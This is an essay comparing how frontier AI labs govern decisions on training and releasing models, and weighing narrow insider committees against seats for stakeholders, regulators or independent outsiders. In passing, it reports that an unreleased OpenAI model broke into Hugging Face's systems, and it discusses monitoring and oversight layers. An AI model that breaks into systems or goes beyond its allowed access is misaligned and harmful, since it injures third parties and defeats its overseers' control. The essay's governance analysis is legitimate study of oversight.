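# Who should sit on the committees that decide on frontier AI: decision-makers only, or stakeholders too

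## Who decides on frontier AI today, and what a seat can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI models. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In each company, a small number of people decide how much computing power and money a project gets, whether to release a finished model to customers, and whether work that looks dangerous has to stop. The term "frontier decision" covers all such choices. These people make them through boards of directors, board committees, internal review groups and, in Anthropic's case, a trust.

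People disagree about who should sit on the committees that decide on frontier AI. A decision-maker has the authority to make a decision and answers for its results. A stakeholder stands to gain or lose from the decision, with or without a say in it. Some people are both, such as a chief executive who owns shares, but most stakeholders in frontier AI have no authority over it, including junior employees, business customers, and people whose work or safety a model might affect. Some people think only those who answer for a decision should sit on the committee that makes it. Others would add seats for outsiders with no stake, for affected groups, or for the state. All four proposals would change existing arrangements, which differ a good deal from company to company.

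### Three kinds of frontier decision

OpenAI faced all three kinds of frontier decision within a few weeks in 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also suspected that a different model, Astra, had reached a critical level of cyberattack skill.

As part of its response, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also put more computing power into studying how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Computing power used for this work is not available for training models or serving customers.

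OpenAI also paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying this would last "as long as it takes to get there".

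The release question became urgent on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place, even during development and whatever its plans for deployment, but it does not bar release.

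In practice, the three kinds of decision overlap. The length of the training pause depended on how much effort OpenAI put into meeting the new standard, which is an allocation decision. A committee that considers only whether to release a model gets involved after earlier decisions have been made.

### A release decision at OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the commercial company it controls. The company is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public purpose. The foundation owns only 26% of the business (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but it appoints and removes every director of the company. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure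 on conditions. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

At OpenAI, a release decision starts with staff. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described a Preparedness Team that tests models for dangerous skills in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs before deployment.

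OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation. Stokel-Walker writes that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release.

After that, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can still stop the release. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, a contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by holding back a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. On safety and security questions, committee members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders'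 financial interests.

The committee had most of this power before the memorandum. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. According to the memorandum, the committee's present authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The October 2025 agreement also requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

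The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. Under Delaware's terms, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The California memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from the company's board.

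Scholars disagree about how much these arrangements matter. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, sees a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, finds the protections stronger than in earlier proposals but worries that directors who sit on both boards will be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Jesse Fried of Harvard, interviewed by Fortune (2026), has nearly the opposite worry, that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors, who dismissed Altman in 2023 and saw him return within days. He concedes that they will probably do nothing drastic soon. Altman chose the current board, and nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board.

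I find the weak point lower down, in the supply of information.

As of 2024, according to Caputo, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal. If the Preparedness Team saw a risk and the advisory group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing, and the board relied on that same group to learn of the risk at all. Kolter's right to see the board's papers helps only with dangers that reach the board. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness Team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, so the early steps of the process may change.

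### Anthropic after its share listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. It too is a public benefit corporation. Its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares, describes five classes of stock that separate ownership of the company from control of it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains this structure.

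The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It also advises the board and the company's leadership. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists their fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that the trust's power over the board would grow in stages until it covered a majority of seats.

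The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through their company, Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and public investors hold the other 49.9% of the vote. Non-founder employees can hold Class E stock, which lets them vote on limited matters.

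An outsider still cannot tell from this who approves a model. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly; it can only change the directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to leave release decisions to the board. Anthropic may still have an internal rule, since a prospectus deals mainly with shares and risks to investors, but shareholders cannot point to one in the prospectus.

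Frazier also calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the mission or weaken the trustees' independence.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), its Institutional Review Committee oversaw the laboratory's human rights policy in 2023 and had already played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google had also announced an external advisory council on AI, but closed it a week later, amid protests over some of the members.

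Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power, but over a different subject. According to Schuett and colleagues, it makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. That authority does not extend to the release of AI models.

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Musk also runs SpaceX, whose recent share listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic's plan spreads control over seven founders. The comparison says something about how Musk arranges control, though little about who reviews an xAI model.

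### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

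The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is also to designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

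Trump called the accord morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful about enforcement. It says that because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them.

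The accord calls for a committee of the board, which means that its members are directors. It calls for these directors to be independent but reserves no seat for a regulator, an employee or a member of the public. Outsiders take part as auditors, who report to the committee but have no vote on it.

### Three reasons for giving someone a place

Proposals for wider committees often list regulators, trade unions, civil society groups and outside scientists together, although the reasons for including them differ.

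Some people have a claim to a seat because they have a stake in the committee's decisions. For example, Hugging Face had a stake in how OpenAI tests its models, which became clear when one of those models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A representative member is a committee member who speaks for a particular group with a stake, such as workers or consumers.

A regulator's claim to be heard rests on a public mandate. California's attorney general signed the memorandum "on behalf of the People of the State of California", under a law that makes him the main supervisor of charitable trusts. He has this claim even if he neither gains nor loses from a model's release.

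Anthropic describes its trustees by their expertise. It also wants them to have no financial interest, which makes them independent members, meaning people who have no material interest in the outcome and represent no group. An expert who owns shares in the company would not be independent, even with the same knowledge.

The reason a member was given a seat matters when judging whether she is doing the job. A union's nominee who knows little about cyberattacks may need good advisers, but she still has a claim to the seat because she is there to speak for employees. The same ignorance would disqualify a member appointed as a security expert, who in turn has no duty to report what employees think.

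Neither the California memorandum nor the reported terms of Anthropic's prospectus creates a seat for a representative member. Anthropic's Class E stock gives employees a limited vote as shareholders, but not a seat.

### From consultation to veto

A place on a committee can carry very different amounts of power. The table runs from the least to the most.

| Form of involvement | What the holder can do | Example |
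|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give a view that the decision-makers may ignore | California's attorney general, whose office can meet senior OpenAI staff every quarter |
| Observer | Attend and see the papers, without a vote | Kolter and Christiano at the board of OpenAI's commercial company |
| Advisory vote | Take part in a formal recommendation that others may reject | A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
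| Full vote | Cast one vote among several in a binding decision | Each of Anthropic's seven directors |
| Veto | Block a decision that the others favour | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

Consultation is weak partly because a company can skip it. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of outside advisers. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned (Schuett et al.), which was about the strongest thing they could do.

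A full vote gives more power, but a single director on a board of seven can be outvoted every time. The four directors whom Anthropic's trust elects can carry any majority decision if they agree, though the way they are chosen doesn't guarantee that they will. One person or committee can use a veto alone. A plain veto can only block decisions, so it cannot make a company spend more on safety research. OpenAI's committee has somewhat more power, since it can also require mitigation measures.

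The same person can rank differently on different bodies. Kolter has no vote on the board of OpenAI's company, but he chairs the committee that can overrule the company on a release. The attorney general ranks lowest in the table, but the memorandum also gives him rights that are separate from its terms on meetings. The foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, and he can hire experts to review such a transaction at the foundation's expense. The memorandum also provides for a San Francisco court to settle disputes over it.

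### The scope of a decision

Even a veto applies only to the questions that reach its holder. The scope of a decision has three parts: the questions a committee takes up (the agenda), the standards by which it judges them (the criteria), and what it may decide (the remedies).

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues listed five choices that a company faces in designing an AI ethics board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. A bad choice on any of the others can undo a good choice of members. For instance, a part-time board may lack the hours to review a company's risk management properly. They also raise the possibility that a new board makes things worse, if other teams rely on its work and assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

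The agenda of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the safety and security of model development and deployment. Its criteria are unusually strict, because members may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that reviewed the restructuring agreements, ranks this rule as the most important of the 20 concessions the two attorneys general obtained. The rule binds every member, including directors who would otherwise consider the share price.

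The White House Accord gives its board committees a narrower job. They receive reports on whether controls work as intended and make sure the company fixes any faults. Many people might not want a model released even if its controls work, and none of the accord's four layers gives the committee the power to block it.

OpenAI's arrangement also limits the remedies available to its Safety and Security Committee. The strongest measure the memorandum says the committee can require is halting a release. It does not mention stopping a training run or deciding what share of computing power goes to monitoring. The committee could argue that both belong to the safety of model development, which it oversees, but it would first have to persuade the company.

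## The case for committees made up only of those who answer for the decision

The simplest proposal for a frontier AI committee is to seat only people who have authority over the decision and who can lose their jobs or reputations if it goes wrong. Supporters of this proposal can still care a great deal about stakeholders but think a committee seat is a poor way to protect them.

The argument has four premises. Someone must be answerable for every decision. Answerability weakens as more people share it. Members with opposed interests bargain when they should be judging the question. And people outside the committee can press their interests in other ways, by suing, negotiating contracts, lobbying for new laws or taking their business elsewhere. If all four are true, giving stakeholders seats makes the committee worse and gains them little. Most of the supporting work is about ordinary companies,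 so it needs some adapting before it applies to AI.

### Answering for a decision

If a model does serious harm after the chief executive alone approved its release, the board knows whom to dismiss. But if a committee of twelve approved it by eight votes to four, each of the eight is hard to hold to account, because the release would have passed without that member's vote. A member nominated by a trade union or charity is harder still to hold to account, because the company doesn't employ her and the organisation that nominated her may approve of how she voted.

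Answerability also needs a standard to judge people by. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), the economist Michael Jensen objected to telling managers to serve everyone with a stake in the company without telling them how to trade one group's interests against another's. He also criticized the "balanced scorecard", a management tool that can rate performance on two dozen measures but never combines them into a single score. A manager under such a system has no principled way to choose, and her superiors have no clear basis for saying that she chose badly. The head of an AI laboratory whose aims include speed, safety, jobs and customer satisfaction could defend almost any release by pointing to whichever aim it served.

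Jensen would judge a company as a whole by a single measure, its long-run value, and have managers look after employees and customers as far as doing so raises that value. Divisions would usually have a different measure, but still only one.

Jensen's argument is about what a committee should aim at, so it settles less about membership than it seems to. A committee of three executives would fail his test if it had five aims, even though a dozen outsiders with one aim might pass. OpenAI and Anthropic already have the problem he describes, even without representative members, because the law gives public benefit corporations several aims. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to his ideal because its members may consider only the mission. But nobody can measure a release's benefit to all of humanity the way an accountant can value a company. Long-run company value is easier to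 measure, but it reflects harm to outsiders only when that harm eventually hurts the company.

### GPT-4 in India

Narrow committees also depend on insiders respecting them. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without their knowledge or the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The article summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

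Microsoft had described the board differently in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). It wrote that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them to, and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. It also said that GPT-4 had gone through this process. This statement came more than two years before the New Yorker's investigation, so it was not a response to the investigation. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 before its general release but after the Indian test had begun.

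If the report is right, the case gives some support to the second premise. Microsoft and OpenAI shared responsibility for one safety review, and when they disagreed, Microsoft went ahead with the test. It did not need OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI could say that it had advised against the test. This would have been harder in a single company with one responsible executive.

It also shows that being answerable for a decision doesn't make people follow their own procedure. An outsider on the board could not have voted on a test that never came before the board, though she might have objected publicly once she learned of it, if her duty of confidentiality allowed that. Giving the board the power to keep the model off Bing's servers would have done more than changing its members.

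### Members who want different things

The best support for the third premise comes from Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he asked why investors own most large companies, rather than workers, customers or suppliers. He calls all these groups "patrons", meaning people who buy from a firm or supply it with something, including capital. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) sets out the same approach more briefly.

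Any group that doesn't own the firm has to deal with it at arm's length, and the firm may exploit that group. Ownership removes the danger for whichever group has it, but ownership has costs as well. Hansmann's rule is to choose the group of owners, *j*, that makes this total smallest:

Oⱼ + (K₁ⱼ + K₂ⱼ + … + Kₙⱼ)

Here Oⱼ is the cost of ownership when group *j* owns the firm, and each K is the cost of contracting for one of the *n* groups of patrons under that ownership. The rule includes costs to everyone, so it doesn't favour investors from the start. Investors are often the lowest-cost owners because Oⱼ is low for them, and Hansmann thinks the main reason is that they largely want the same thing.

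When owners want different things, they spend time informing each other, arguing, and forming and breaking coalitions. They also make worse decisions. Suppose three owners vote on a safety measure that would cost two of them $1 million each and save the third $10 million. The measure loses by two votes to one, although it would have left the three together $8 million better off. Owners who are better informed or who control the agenda can also tilt the result towards themselves.

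Hansmann's evidence is the pattern of firms that survive. Partnerships of two or three people often combine different interests, such as when one partner supplies the money and another runs the business. He finds that when firms have more owners, those owners almost always have similar interests. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, though handling several would spread their risks. Some leading law firms used to divide profits strictly by partners' age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but avoided quarrels over pay. Interests can diverge even within one group. A review of his book gives the example of older workers who want the firm to take fewer risks than younger ones do.

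The franchise case is the closest to AI safety. Franchisees often jointly own their franchisor in hardware and groceries, but rarely in fast food. Hansmann suggests this is probably because a fast-food chain has to punish outlets that let standards slip, sometimes by expelling them, and co-owners find it hard to treat one another so harshly. A committee whose members each protect a constituency might find it just as hard to halt a project that one of those constituencies depends on.

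He acknowledges that systematic evidence is lacking on how quickly mixed ownership becomes rare as the number of owners grows, and that it is unclear whether the main harm comes from slow procedure or bad decisions. Direct measurements of board size and delay would be better evidence than the habits of law firms.

Hansmann's theory is also about owners, who control the firm and keep its profits, whereas one representative on a board of seven does neither. A release committee that decides only whether a model is safe enough may have less to bargain over than owners who must run a whole business. And someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have bought from the AI company or supplied it with anything, in which case she isn't a patron and his formula doesn't cover her.

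One of Hansmann's own findings weakens the first premise. He thinks who owns a company matters a good deal more than how tightly the owners control its managers. In Denmark, companies controlled by nonprofit foundations, which have no owners to answer to, made up half the value of the stock exchange and seemed to perform as well as investor-controlled companies. Hansmann allows that Denmark may be a special case, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company goes wrong unless someone with money at stake is watching it.

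### Bebchuk and Tallarita on directors' discretion

The fourth premise is that outsiders can protect themselves without a seat. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) criticise "stakeholderism", which relies on directors and top executives to look after stakeholders of their own accord. They do not argue for this premise, or against stakeholders on boards in general.

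Bebchuk and Tallarita's main example is a 2019 statement in which the chief executives of the Business Roundtable, an association of large US companies, promised to run their firms for the benefit of all stakeholders. They examined directors' pay at twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the association's board. On average, 56% of that pay came as company stock, and none of the companies mentioned stakeholders' interests as a reason for how it set pay. Shareholders, unlike stakeholders, can also vote directors out. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that in US states with laws that let directors protect stakeholders, corporate leaders had not used their discretion to do so.

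They also conclude that directors who claim to serve everyone become harder for shareholders to hold to account, which is close to Jensen's worry. In their view, promises to serve everyone also reduce the pressure for laws that would actually help, such as labour protections, consumer regulation and carbon taxes.

None of this counts by itself against giving stakeholders votes. Bebchuk and Tallarita say that directors neglect stakeholders partly because stakeholders have no vote, and that fixing directors' incentives would require giving stakeholders influence over board elections and changing executive pay. They don't recommend this, because they think such reforms have limits and considerable drawbacks. An opponent of stakeholder seats would have to make that argument separately.

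Their criticism does apply to some narrow committees. A board of insiders who own stock and promise to keep the public's interests in mind is exactly what they warn against.

### Zuckerberg's version

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a simpler version of the fourth premise in September 2026. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for AI companies to slow down together. Zuckerberg replied on X that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training, and can take its own steps to do so (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown*, 2026).

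Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason and a legal one. He said users won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He also said companies face "significant" liability if their models cause harm. As an example, he cited Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same.

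Zuckerberg was arguing about coordination between companies, and the quoted passages do not discuss who should sit on a committee within one. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) goes further than his words by describing Meta as opposed to any private or public body governing AI oversight. He does welcome outsiders as independent evaluators and advisers. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he calls them "industry best practice" and wants a larger and more varied supply of them. That fits well with the narrow view, in which outsiders test the model and give advice, while the company decides and takes the blame.

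The alternative he was rejecting may also restrict competition, because rivals would decide together how fast to develop their products. Amodei had asked for antitrust permission to do this. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests from AI companies, according to Thomas.

### Where law and markets fall short

The fourth premise, that law and markets protect outsiders, is the weakest. Customers can leave and injured people can sue, which protects them from many everyday harms. But these protections work much less well when a harm is very large, spread over many people, or impossible to undo.

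The first problem is the size of the possible damage, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a company worth $50 billion releases a model that does $500 billion of damage, courts can take only the $50 billion. A safeguard that would have cut the damage to $100 billion would have saved the public $400 billion and the shareholders nothing, so fear of liability gives them no reason to pay for it. Hansmann notes that limited liability towards accident victims is arguably inefficient and may survive because potential victims are so badly placed to organise against it.

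Spread-out harms are hard to sue over for a similar reason. If ten million people each lose $100, they have lost $1 billion in total, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. Governments can sometimes step in, as US states did when they sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the lawsuits, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement supports Zuckerberg's claim that liability can be significant, even when the alleged victims are numerous and young. But it came after the alleged harm, and if the states' allegations were true, the threat of such a bill evidently hadn't prevented the conduct.

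Money can't remedy some harms. A company can't recall the copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them, and damages can't bring back people who died in an attack that a model made easier.

Customer pressure is also incomplete, because it doesn't protect people who aren't customers. Zuckerberg is probably right that people will avoid an agent that disobeys them, but an agent that helps its user break into a hospital's computers has pleased its customer, and the hospital had no say in the purchase.

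### Better law instead of more seats

A defender of narrow committees can accept all of this and still oppose adding seats. If liability is too weak, legislators can strengthen it, for instance by requiring AI companies to carry insurance or by making shareholders pay when a company can't. Bebchuk and Tallarita, who describe themselves as sympathetic to stakeholders, make this general argument about companies. A law also protects people more widely than a seat on one company's committee, because it binds every company in its territory.

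The history of American life insurance offers some support. In the early nineteenth century, people who bought life insurance had to trust a company to stay solvent for decades. An investor-owned insurer could gamble with the premiums or pay them out as dividends, so only insurers owned by their policyholders could sell lifetime policies. Around the middle of the century, states began to regulate insurers' reserves. After that, Hansmann explains, policyholders no longer needed to own their insurer to be protected.

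But he also explains that regulation worked there because insurers held mostly financial investments, whose risks a regulator could see, and because it was fairly easy to calculate what they would owe. Attempts to protect lenders to other kinds of company by regulating the companies' investments mostly failed. Frontier AI looks more like the second case. A regulator who wanted AI companies to hold reserves against a catastrophe would need to know how likely it was and how much it would cost, and nobody can calculate that from past claims.

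A stakeholder on the committee couldn't calculate it either, but she would be there before the release, when she could still ask for a delay. The life insurance example also partly undercuts the narrow view, because policyholders relied on companies they owned until the law caught up. Seats on AI committees could serve stakeholders in the same way, though Bebchuk and Tallarita's warning would then apply too, that legislators who see stakeholders on the committees may feel less need to write the law.

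## The case for outsiders without a stake

An old legal rule forbids people to judge their own cases. A judge who owns shares in a company must hand any lawsuit against it to a colleague, however fair she believes herself to be. Some people would apply the same rule to the committees that decide on frontier AI. They share the worry that members will bargain for their own side, but they argue that executives have interests too, so a committee of insiders has the same problem. They would seat outsiders who don't work for the company and have no special stake in its decision.

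A union's nominee is there to press for what employees want. An outsider should act more like a judge, hearing the employees, the shareholders and the people a model might harm, and then deciding by a standard that none of them wrote for the occasion. Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model broke into, could testify before a committee of such outsiders but would have no claim to a seat on it.

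A rule against having any stake would, taken literally, leave nobody to serve, since everyone has some stake in a technology that might cause a catastrophe. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), a case about federal judges' pay. The justices ruled on it despite their own interest because any judge who could have replaced them had the same interest. A workable rule for AI committees would have to be limited to special stakes, such as shares, a salary, a supply contract or a job at a rival.

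Even that rule excludes many of the people who know the subject best. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The commentary supports the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, partly because the bill would create a market for independent verification and so draw engineers and auditors into careers outside the labs. Until such careers are common, a committee may have to choose between members who understand the test results and members with no ties to the industry.

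### Three conditions from members of Meta's Oversight Board

Kenji Yoshino, an American professor of constitutional law, and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer, give the most detailed recent version of this view. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outsiders that rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) replied to a post in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for both legislation and self-governance by the industry. Yoshino and Lemos agree that laws are necessary but expect them to lag, because companies have usually moved on by the time legislators respond to one generation of technology.

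They set three conditions for effective oversight:

- The overseers must be independent and representative. They need the power to make decisions that bind the company, money that it cannot claw back, and control over their own membership. They should also come from many regions and cultures.
- The standards they apply must be beyond the company's power to change for everyday convenience. A company can write them itself if it commits to them in advance, or the overseers can use an outside source such as international human rights law.
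- The public must be able to see what the overseers decide, how they decide it and how the company responds. Published decisions create precedents, and they give critics something to examine.

Yoshino and Lemos add that, at a minimum, members should have fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, and the company should have to reply publicly to advice as well as to binding decisions. They find that even Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of these standards, mainly because its governing agreement is secret.

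The condition about standards is probably the hardest to meet for frontier AI. A judge needs a law to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could serve as one, but the company has already begun to rewrite it. Human rights law is much harder for a company to change, and it offers a lot of guidance on when someone may restrict speech. But no treaty sets an acceptable probability that a new model will help somebody make a biological weapon. Outsiders who had to decide that for themselves would be making policy, and the comparison with judges would no longer justify their power.

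### Where independence and representation part

Yoshino and Lemos want overseers who are "both independent and representative". Before the Oversight Board existed, New America's Open Technology Institute likewise urged Facebook to make sure the board would be independent and represent diverse voices, in *Facebook's Oversight Board for Content Decisions Must Promote Greater Transparency and Accountability* (2019).

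The Board returned to both ideas on 1 October 2026 in an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board wrote that any oversight body needs a diverse membership and cannot work in isolation, and that overseers must be independent of the companies they oversee.

The two ideas are compatible as long as "representative" describes where members come from. A member from Brazil can explain how a rule works there, even though Brazilians didn't choose him and can't remove him. The ideas conflict if the word means that members speak for the people of their region, because those people would then need a way to replace a member who ignored them, and they could use it to punish a member for a vote.

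The design features settle this conflict in favour of independence. If members can lose their seats only for cause, no constituency can recall them, and if the body picks its own members, no constituency can nominate them. The "representative" overseers Yoshino and Lemos describe are like a varied bench of judges, and they do not give affected groups a voice in the decision.

### How the Oversight Board works

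The Board has 20 members. Yoshino told Lawfare that he thinks of its work as a little like judicial review. The Board tests Meta's decisions against the company's published community standards, which he likens to statutes, and against international human rights law.

Under the Board's 2019 charter, Facebook (now Meta) chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other early members with them. Since then, a committee of the Board has selected new members, and the trustees of a separate trust have formally appointed them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for decisions on content. So Meta had a large say in choosing the first members, but it can't dismiss one who rules against it.

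Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, according to Just Security. The commentary finds that this has not compromised the Board's independence, but treats it as a weakness and suggests a fund that a whole industry would pay into. Meta cannot take back what it has already given, but it can decline to give more, so a board that wants to still exist in ten years has reason to consider how Meta will react to its decisions.

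Meta must follow the Board's decisions on whether a particular post stays up. Yoshino and Lemos write that by July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. The recommendations aren't binding, but Meta had adopted roughly 75% of them "either whole or in part". That figure is the Board's own count. It includes partial adoption and weights minor and major changes equally, so it is weak evidence of how far the Board has changed Meta's conduct.

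In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at the company. The co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups called on the whole Board to resign. The Board stayed and promised to examine how the new policies affected its cases.

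Later, the Board studied Meta's plan to extend Community Notes to other countries. These user-written labels had already replaced professional fact-checks in the United States. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, the Board advised Meta not to introduce them in some countries.

This limits what the Board's record can show about frontier AI. A ruling on one post is most like a ruling on one chatbot answer. Releasing a model is more like the policy change of January 2025, which affected every user at once and in which the Board had no say. Meta can also restore a post it wrongly removed, but a company can't take back model weights it has published. Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but think many of the structural principles carry over. They may be right about secure terms and published reasons,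 but the Board's experience gives much less reason to think a company would let outsiders bind it on a decision worth billions of dollars.

No other company has accepted the Board's authority. In July 2026 the Board published tests of ten AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and reported that the models might be restricting free expression. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board has no formal way to influence those companies' policies, and none of them had publicly shown interest in working with it.

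### A self-regulator for frontier AI

A board like Meta's oversees one company. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would cover the whole industry and have the US government's backing. He suggested it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

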